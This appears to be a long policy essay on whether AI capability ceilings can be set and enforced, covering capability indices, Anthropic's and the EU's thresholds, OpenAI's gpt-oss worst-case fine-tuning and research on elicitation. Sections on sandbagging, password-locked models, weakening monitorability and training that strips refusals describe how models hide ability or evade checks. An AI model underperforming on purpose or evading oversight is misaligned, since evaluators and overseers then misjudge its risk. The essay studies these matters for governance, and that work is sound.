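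Because each model gets only one C, the fit averages out the model's strengths and weaknesses. If a hacking benchmark and an office-work benchmark have the same difficulty and slope, a model that scores 90% on one and 50% on the other gets the same capability as a model that scores 70% on both. GPT-6 Astra's large lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in hacking, for example, barely shows on the index.

A high score doesn't guarantee competence at ordinary work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

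Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, as a thermometer does, so a rise of five points may not mean the same improvement at 130 as at 160. A rule that let the best model gain five points a year would be easy to check, but nobody could be sure that it held progress to a steady pace.

The index also doesn't show where people fall on it. Epoch AI could enter human scores as if they came from another model, but the result would depend heavily on which benchmarks it used. Someone who can solve nearly every visual puzzle but almost no research mathematics problems would score high if most of the benchmarks were puzzles and low if most were mathematics. The method works for AI models because their scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, but a person's strengths follow a different pattern.

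## Anthropic's thresholds and the EU AI Act: testing or counting compute

Anthropic and the European Union already use thresholds to sort AI models by how dangerous they might be. Anthropic tests its models and compares the results with written descriptions of dangerous abilities. The EU's AI Act starts from the amount of computation used in training. A developer whose model crosses either threshold takes on extra duties and may still sell the model, so neither threshold is a cap on capability. But companies, regulators and outside reviewers have now applied both to real models, which gives some evidence of how each would work as a limit.

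### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The ninth version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has been in effect since 8 July. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons (CB-1 and CB-2) and one for automated research.

| Threshold | A system reaches it if | People in the comparison |
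|---|---|---|
| CB-1, known weapons | It can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Someone with an undergraduate science degree |
| CB-2, new weapons | It can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now holds back the development of new weapons | One of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
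| Automated AI research | It could "fully substitute" for Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | The company's whole research staff |

Each of these is a human-level standard for a single field. CB-2 also specifies more of the comparison than most definitions of human level do. In CB-2, the team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, the weapon is at least as harmful as COVID-19, and the baseline is a team with only the best AI models of 2023. Like the 2010 cut-off that Genewein and colleagues use, the 2023 limit stops the human standard from rising as people get better tools.

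Anthropic explains the doubling of AI progress with an example. If training compute grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold. If training compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which normally takes three years. AI that only doubled the speed of algorithmic progress would raise the overall pace by half, leaving the company below the threshold.

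Other companies set different thresholds. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework set a "High" level for models that help novices make known biological or chemical threats, and a "Critical" level for models that let experts develop highly dangerous new ones. One test for its Critical level of self-improvement is whether AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. A company that had just reached Anthropic's doubling would be far from that fivefold speedup. OpenAI also has thresholds for hacking, which are not on Anthropic's list. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework includes a level for AI that can automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost. Google DeepMind also sets lower alert levels to give some warning before a model reaches the main thresholds.

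### Two decisions about biological weapons

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, says that the company treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The word "treats" leaves room for doubt. Anthropic first applied the protections that go with CB-1 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. So a model can count as reaching CB-1 because the company can't show that it falls short.

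The decision determines which safeguards the model gets. The policy requires Anthropic to maintain classifiers that block dangerous requests, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for finding ways past the classifiers, and security against theft. Opus 5.5 went on sale with the same expanded biological safeguards as the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

Anthropic decided that Opus 5.5 did not meet the CB-2 threshold because of the model's weaknesses. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, another recent model, and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. Under this reasoning, as under the "all skills must pass" rule for uneven ability, a model could cross the threshold as soon as its developer fixes the last weakness.

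In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) described the CB-2 decision as much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic had revised the threshold's wording in May to match the danger it had in mind more closely.

In November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again judged it to be below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main evidence, an exercise in which people had 16 hours to plan a difficult scientific project with the model's help. One scenario was about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other was about rare earths. Graders scored the written reports.

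| Measure | Result with Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|
| Participants who said the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model | 13 of 16 (bacteriophages), 14 of 16 (rare earths) |
| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the work without the model | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 |
| Highest feasibility score for any report so far | 3 out of 10 |

At eight hours a day, 15 working days is 120 hours, so the model made the work about 7.5 times as fast. Assuming teams also had 16 hours with Opus 5.5, that model made it about 4.2 times as fast. A regulator who looked only at time saved would see rapid progress towards the threshold, even from a model that still couldn't produce a workable plan. Anthropic gave more weight to feasibility than to time saved. It found that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but overestimated how new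 its ideas were and misjudged which technical details were important.

Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but objects that Anthropic doesn't say what score would have changed it. He expects models to improve gradually until one overcomes the remaining failures, and he doubts that this method would catch that model in advance. The objection is fair, and it is stronger for a legal limit, since a developer can't plan to stay under one that depends on experts' overall impression. But developers could train towards a fixed score, and a regulator would have to ignore worrying evidence the score didn't cover.

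### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Written plans and test answers also don't show whether someone could make a weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with work in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025, on tasks modelled on laboratory work with viruses. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either.

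Those percentages amount to four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, it would have needed roughly 320 people in each group. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models are also more than a year old, and the participants were novices, so the trial provides little evidence about CB-2 or Mythos 5.2.

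The trial does bear on CB-1. By the time it took place, in the summer of 2025, Anthropic was already treating its best model as if it had reached that threshold. The company may still have been right to do so, because safeguards cost far less than a catastrophe and the trial doesn't rule out a modest effect. But Anthropic applied the threshold when it lost confidence that its model was safe, which can happen well before novices succeed in a laboratory.

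### Judging whether AI speeds up AI research

The threshold for automated research has moved even further from ordinary testing. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the version of the threshold then in force, but acknowledged that confidently ruling out that a model had reached it was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. By August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated: models scored too high for the tests to tell them apart.

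Outside testers can still set new tasks. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release and tested it on five tasks. One was a version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not try to check whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policy.

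Anthropic made that decision itself. The Opus 5.5 system card says that the model was far from being able to replace the company's researchers, and that internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI.

In November, METR published two studies based on much fuller access, including to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The second study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it found that capabilities were advancing about twice as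 fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably explained most of the acceleration.

In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so the low end of that range would mean about 17-fold growth and the high end 729-fold. The threshold is 81-fold, so the evidence is compatible with a company being well below it or far above it.

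The choice of baseline adds to the uncertainty. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with the fastest extended progress the company has seen without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. People can disagree about when AI's help became significant. Mowshowitz reports that the comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index or something like it. Lewis's warning applies here, because "twice as fast" has no fixed meaning on a scale whose steps may be unequal. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have declared the threshold crossed when it released Mythos 5.2.

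Readers can't settle the dispute because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

METR's October review covered a different part of the same risk report, the danger that misaligned models might carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings. Anthropic's threshold for this danger depends on how much people rely on a system and what it can access, as well as on its abilities. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing,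 and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. An argument based on limited capability weakens with each more capable model, which is a reason to take a capability ceiling seriously. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Because they were the people best placed to check the tests, their doubt is a reason for caution about using tests to enforce a ceiling.

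### The EU's line at 10^25 FLOP

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since nobody can measure that directly for every new model, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

1. The developer estimates the model's training compute. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 advise doing this before the main training run begins.
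2. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP or learning that the model will pass it.
3. The developer may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the group.
4. The Commission can designate other models too, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It considers the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users, among other things.
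5. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

Developers of models in this group must test them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft. The guidelines also set a lower threshold: training compute above 10^23 FLOP is a sign that a model which generates text, speech, images or video is general-purpose. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a company can normally do a great deal of post-training without taking on those duties.

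These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. The Next Web reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, written before any of this took effect, Caputo (2025) expected the compute line to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests. The line gives a definite answer, while the other routes into the group require the Commission, which has limited staff, to examine a model closely. Caputo also pointed out that the Act regulates "models", although systems and agents may become the larger source of risk.

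California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's. Since January 2026, it has applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers must publish information about these models and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The revenue condition spares small companies the heavier duties, but it measures a company's ability to pay for compliance, not the danger of its models. The 10^26 figure also appeared in a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Caputo notes that the order had a second threshold for data centres capable of more than 10^20 FLOP per second, the same speed at which Aguirre would cap AI systems.

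A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe but falls outside California's law. Neither threshold corresponds to a known change in what models can do, and as algorithms improve, developers will be able to train more capable models without crossing either one.

### Comparing compute with tests

The five questions for any ceiling show where each method is weak.

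| Question | Training compute | Tests of dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Does it track danger? | Loosely, and less well as algorithms improve | More closely, but only for dangers that someone has named |
| Can anyone know it before the system exists? | Yes, from the planned design and data | No, apart from forecasts |
| Can an outsider check it? | Often, from computing records | Only with access to the model, expert testers and evidence the company may keep secret |
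| What gets round it? | Distillation, long reasoning and better data | Weak testing, later improvements in scaffolding and changes to the threshold's wording |
| What if the level is wrong? | Harmless large models face duties and dangerous small ones escape them | Experts may disagree about which side of the line a model is on |

The most serious weakness of testing for a ceiling is that it comes after the developer has built the system. Anthropic tried to allow for this by including a safety buffer in its first policy. Tests were supposed to show that a model would stay below a threshold even after a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 the company reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to show this, and that current techniques couldn't make such predictions with confidence.

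Even a reliable buffer would now last less time. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a sixfold increase takes about ten months. If the pace doubles, it takes about five. Tests would then have to run twice as often to give the same protection, while each test also takes longer because the tasks do.

A regulator can know a model's compute in advance, unlike its test results, but compute doesn't directly measure what the model can do. Mythos 5.2's compute would have been the same whether it scored 3 or 9 out of 10 for feasibility.

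The EU combines the two methods. It uses compute to determine which developers must test their models, much as Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as a first filter. The test results then help determine what happens next. Companies that follow the Act's voluntary code of practice must define levels of risk in terms of model capabilities and state which levels they would accept.

Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, 10 of them dangerous, and regulators use a compute threshold to choose which models to test. Forty models exceed the threshold, including 9 of the dangerous ones. The tests correctly identify 7 of those 9 and wrongly flag 3 of the 31 harmless ones. Regulators examine only a fifth of all models and find 7 of the 10 dangerous ones. They miss two that passed the tests and one that was below the threshold.

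The compute threshold becomes a less useful filter as small models improve. If it selected only 5 of 10 dangerous models for testing, even perfect tests would miss the other 5. The test results wouldn't show this, because models below the threshold aren't tested. The Commission can designate models by other criteria, but that helps only if someone notices a small model worth designating. Testing a random sample of models just below the threshold would be a more dependable way to find out whether it misses too many dangerous ones.

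### Turning a threshold into a ceiling

None of these lines limits capability by itself. Anthropic sells the same model in two equally capable forms, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology and hacking safeguards and is available to everyone, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. Public safety then depends on the safeguards working, and according to the blog post on the August risk report, Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice.

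If a model crossed the threshold for automated research, Anthropic would be committed to stronger security projects, closer monitoring of its own AI development and systematic checks of its models' behaviour. Any risk report with significant redactions would also need full external review. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and therefore when that requirement begins, although it has invited reviews from METR without being required to.

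The policy commits Anthropic to delaying development if it has or will soon have a model above that threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay would last as needed until the company can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the February 2026 rewrite turned some of the company's earlier unilateral commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic reasons that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may lead AI development.

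A 2023 proposal addressed this problem by making all the leading developers stop together. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out five steps.

1. Developers or outside testers check the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, stops work on similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
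3. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models too.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the safeguards meet agreed standards.

The arrangement could rest on public pressure, an agreement between companies, a shared auditor or a law. Alaga and Schuett warn that an agreement between competitors to stop work might violate antitrust rules. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought AGI companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

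Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as "sufficiently dangerous". They want the threshold to be very high, because a pause is so disruptive, but still low enough to catch every model capable of severe harm. Anthropic's biology thresholds show how hard it is to do both. If CB-1 had triggered a pause across the industry, development would have stopped in May 2025. Hong and colleagues later found that models of about that generation gave novices no significant benefit. Developers would have had good reason to be annoyed, and the next warning would have been harder to act on. A pause at CB-2 would have avoided that false alarm, but it would depend on a judgement that Anthropic itself finds increasingly unclear.

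A ceiling would also change the developer's incentives. Treating a model as dangerous when in doubt costs a developer fairly little money if it only means adding classifiers and refusing some requests. If it means that the model can't be sold and competitors must stop too, the developer has a strong reason to find a weakness that keeps the model under the limit, or to test less thoroughly. A ceiling based on tests would therefore need testers who don't work for the developer and can see the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's reports. It would also need a rule for uncertain results. With an estimate of 1.3 to 3 times the normal pace and a limit of 2, a rule that stops development whenever a breach is plausible would stop it now, while a rule that requires proof would probably let it continue.

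Deciding which models count as "similar" means looking at inputs again. When one model fails, other developers need to know which of their own projects to stop, including unfinished models they can't yet test. Alaga and Schuett suggest judging similarity by architecture, size, training data or compute, and leave the exact measure to later research. A test result for one model would then become an input limit for the rest, for example a ban on new training runs above half the failed model's compute. Unlike the 10^25 FLOP threshold, that limit would start with a direct connection to a known danger, but the connection would weaken over time, as with any input limit.

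## OpenAI's gpt-oss tests: ability that evaluations miss

A ceiling based on tests restricts only the ability that the tests bring out. Researchers call bringing out a model's ability elicitation, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test shows and the ability someone could get from the model. If testers try less hard than later users do, a model that tested below the limit can exceed it in use.

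### Why a test gives a lower bound

Passing a test shows that a model can do the task, barring luck or cheating, but failing doesn't show that it can't. The testers may have written a poor prompt, allowed too few attempts, left out a useful tool or skipped training on that kind of task.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate like a professional but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. Showing that a model lacks a capability in this sense is hard, because a better prompt may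 exist that nobody has found. Small details of a prompt can matter; in one earlier experiment, some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

The gap can also be larger than the difference between one model and the next. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports a METR finding that results on certain agentic tasks varied much more with elicitation than with model version.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Its score would then understate its ability even on a well-designed test. Evaluators might detect this by reading the model's written reasoning, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

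### What OpenAI did with gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released the parameters of gpt-oss-120b, so anyone could download the model and train it further. Tests of the released version would have been a poor guide to what an attacker could turn it into. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking before testing it. They wanted to know whether an attacker could bring it up to the "High" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, and whether the model would add much to what other open models could already do.

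OpenAI imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, access to specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Some of the further training made the model stop refusing dangerous requests, and the rest gave it practice in biology, with a web browser, and in hacking exercises, with a computer terminal. OpenAI never released the strengthened versions.

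The clearest example of an elicitation gap came from a test of long written answers about biological threats. The released model scored 0% because it always refused to answer, while the strengthened model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. A regulator who relied on the first score would have wrongly concluded that the model was unable to answer the questions.

Wallace and colleagues compared the strengthened model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

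| Biology test | Expert baseline | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on biological threats | About 20% | Worse | No clear difference |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Not given | Worse | Clearly better |

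On four further tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit, the strengthened model scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The comparison with DeepSeek R1 somewhat favors gpt-oss, because OpenAI did not give the other open models the same extra training.

The extra training made little difference in hacking. Any gain on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded in any of five simulated networks without hints. Most failures occurred because the model managed its time badly, had trouble using its tools or gave up too soon on promising approaches, problems that have little to do with hacking.

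Wallace and colleagues also estimated how far persistence alone would get an attacker. They fitted the curve

success after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α allows for the fact that a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If attempts were independent, α would be 1. The curve implies that the model would need about 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. At $10 an attempt, the average in AISI's short cyber tasks, that is about $3,700 per exercise. Wallace and colleagues think a well-funded attacker could do this on a private copy of the target, but that so many attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

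### How far the model was from "High"

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the strengthened gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company gave no figure for how far below High the model was. It relied largely on a comparison with o3, which it had already judged to be below High and which beat the strengthened model on most tests.

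OpenAI considered all its models well below the threshold in hacking, so the margin there seems to have been wide. The margin was smaller in biology, where OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High a month earlier. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods, describes o3 as close to the threshold. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so much depended on the fourth, which tested finding errors in protocols. The strengthened gpt-oss still scored below the experts on that test, although OpenAI had built training examples for the skill.

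METR made 17 recommendations under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI approve what METR published. METR judged that OpenAI had implemented eight of them and only partly addressed another, which concerned the criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. Outsiders can see that the model scored below o3 on most tests, but they can't tell what score OpenAI would have considered too high.

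The "worst case" score is also a lower bound on the model's ability, though a closer one than the released model's score. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their scaffolding was simple, and that an attacker might restore biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. METR adds that the study did not cover better-resourced groups, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate purposes and then releases it for others to build on.

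The comparison with o3 is now out of date. By August 2026, open models were only a few months behind the best closed ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued. They also warned that if each release is judged by how much it adds to existing models, a series of small steps could carry open models past the threshold without any one release standing out. A ceiling avoids this problem only if it stays at a fixed level of ability.

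### Recovering abilities that researchers have hidden

OpenAI's study can't show how much ability the testers missed, because nobody knows the most that gpt-oss can do. To check an elicitation method, researchers need a model whose ability they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them to perform well only when a password appeared in the prompt. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. The share recovered is

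(score after elicitation − score without password) / (score with password − score without password)

If a model scores 25% without the password and 85% with it, a method that raises the score to 82% has recovered 95% of the hidden ability.

Further training often worked with very little data. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration usually recovered most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subject could also recover ability in other subjects, even when the researchers had used a different password for each.

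The method failed under conditions that matter for a human-level limit. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the tested model's score stayed well below its true ability on several tasks, however many demonstrations the researchers used. Rewarding correct answers without any demonstrations worked poorly in mathematics when the model's first attempts were so bad that it rarely had a success to learn from. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that training may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people demonstrating the task. Testers checking for ability above that of the best experts will always face this problem, because no one can demonstrate the task at that level. They can still reward correct answers where a program can check them, as in much of hacking, but this is harder to do in a field like experimental design.

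Later experiments have mostly confirmed the good results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models on one correct demonstration of the test being used. This recovered all the hidden ability in both models that were hiding any. Better prompts did not recover it reliably. Training on a different task worked when a model hid its ability broadly, but not when it hid only a particular skill.

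Taylor and colleagues also found that training could do more than recover hidden abilities. It would have raised one model's score on a hacking test by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. Ordinary models with no hidden abilities gained up to 10 points on some tests of knowledge and reasoning. Training can therefore add abilities as well as reveal existing ones, so anyone defining a ceiling has to specify whether both count. Both should count for an open model, since any user can do the same training. For a closed model that customers can't retrain, the smaller gain better indicates what they could do, though someone who stole the parameters could still get the larger one.

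*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared several methods for recovering models' hidden abilities. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and further training could recover the abilities, but steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it runs, could not. For writing code, only further training worked. Le and colleagues then used a different kind of steering, which recovered 94–101% of the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions in eleven models of up to 32 billion parameters, about as much as further training did. It also recovered 94% and 99% in two of the models from *The Elicitation Game*, but only 44% in a third. It failed on models altered by circuit breaking, a safety technique that disrupts a model's internal activity at every step.

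This steering method needs a few recordings of the model performing honestly, which a regulator may not have for an ability that nobody has seen. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which switches off selected parts of a model. It recovered some hidden ability in all four models tested, but the amount varied.

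The high recovery rates in these experiments are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well the methods would work on a real model. Researchers hid most of these abilities with a small amount of late training, which is fairly easy to undo. When Greenblatt and colleagues built the password into tiny models from the start, unlocking the models took two to four times as much data. Their experiments also cover only abilities that a model could show with the right prompt, not what it could do with better tools or much more training.

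### How an unchanged model can pass the limit

Suppose a rule bars any model that solves more than 50 of 100 dangerous tasks when testers can spend up to $10 on each task. A program checks the answers. In January, one attempt costs $10. A model always solves 20 of the tasks, solves another 40 half the time and never solves the rest, so testers can expect it to solve 40. The model is certified, and nobody changes its parameters afterwards.

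| Change, added to those above it | Expected number of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| January: one attempt per task | 20 + 40 × 0.5 = 40 |
| Running costs halve, so $10 buys two attempts | 20 + 40 × 0.75 = 50 |
| New scaffolding raises the success rate on the middle 40 tasks to 70% per attempt | 20 + 40 × 0.91 ≈ 56 |
| A new tool makes five of the unsolved tasks easy | 61 |

By December, the model is well over the limit. The January test was accurate for January's prices and software, but the certificate relied on those staying the same.

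Davidson and colleagues describe a similar case, in which scaffolding from 2023 helped GPT-3.5 outperform GPT-4 on a programming test when GPT-4 was prompted with only a few worked examples. GPT-4 had probably taken ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, though the scaffolding used about 80 times the usual inference compute.

### Allowing for the gap in a ceiling

A rule could state how much elicitation a certificate requires, including the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of further training. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company 75% on this point for promising to use further training, better prompts and teams of agents, with resources matched to those of likely attackers. It recommends more detail on those resources and on the compute for further training. OpenAI's gpt-oss study was more specific about the attacker's budget. If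 every certificate required $1 million of computing, testing 40 models a year would cost $40 million, not including specialists' pay. Testers would also have to build the kind of system the rule forbids, then delete it or guard it against theft.

A safety margin, like the buffer in Anthropic's first policy, would allow for improvements that testers can't try yet. Davidson and colleagues recommend one, and their survey gives a rough idea of how large it would have to be. If training compute affects scores as Mertens and colleagues estimate, a limit of 60% on a test would need a pass mark of about 46% to allow for an improvement worth five times the training compute, and 35% for one worth 20 times. Both studies cover older models, and nobody knows how far the gains from several improvements add up. A margin would also exclude models that score between the pass mark and the limit but would never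 have crossed the limit, and alignment researchers might need some of those models.

Regulators could use a smaller margin if they retested models whenever elicitation improved. They could try each new scaffold on a few certified models and retest the rest only if it helped. Even so, retesting 40 certified models four times a year would mean 160 tests, and METR needs one to two weeks for each model it measures. Companies that had built products on a certified model could lose it at short notice. Retesting also does little good for open models, because nobody can recall parameters that people have already downloaded. An open model would need a margin large enough at release to cover every later improvement in elicitation.

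The strictest option is to treat a model as over the limit until its developer shows otherwise. Anthropic does something like this when it applies safeguards because it can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold. If used to enforce a ceiling, this rule could ban every new model, because nobody can prove that no other prompt would draw out more ability. A workable version would have to specify what evidence is enough, such as failure by a wide margin after a set amount of further training. By that standard, gpt-oss-120b would probably have passed in hacking, because even the strengthened version made no progress in the simulated networks without hints. It might well have failed in biology, where it performed about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests and OpenAI would not disclose the threshold.

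## GPT-4: predicting ability before training

A developer who must not build a model above a capability ceiling has to forecast the model's ability before training it. The best-known public attempt to do this was for GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts that proved accurate and a task on which a forecast based on the trend among smaller models would have been wrong.

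### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI first predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of prediction error. It trained a series of small models by the same methods, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the usual scaling law relating loss L to compute C, L(C) = aC^b + c, where c is the irreducible loss and b is negative. Subtracting c and taking logarithms gives log(L − c) = log a + b log C, a straight line that a developer can fit to small models and extend to a large one. OpenAI made its forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the forecast was accurate.

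The prediction was easier than the 10,000-fold difference in compute suggests, because if the exponent b were −0.05, that much extra compute would cut the removable part of the loss by only 37%.

OpenAI's other forecast was of GPT-4's coding ability, measured on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python programs. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) also followed a power law in training compute, αC^(−k). It fitted this law to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then extrapolated to GPT-4. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

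Omitting the hardest problems matters for a ceiling, which is mostly about abilities that small models lack. The method needs problems that even the small models solve occasionally, because a pass rate of zero gives no trend to extend.

Forecasts of this kind would still be possible under a strict compute limit. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The runs used to forecast its loss each took at most one ten-thousandth of that, or about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and MIRI's draft treaty would not require runs that small to be reported.

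The misleading task was Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was worth taking. The right answer depends on the odds, but the worked examples in the prompt can lead a model to judge by whether the bet won. Larger models did worse than smaller ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that scores fell below chance at around 10^22 FLOP. GPT-4 reversed the trend. If a dangerous skill followed the same pattern, each larger model would look safer than the last until one suddenly had the skill.

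### From loss to useful skill

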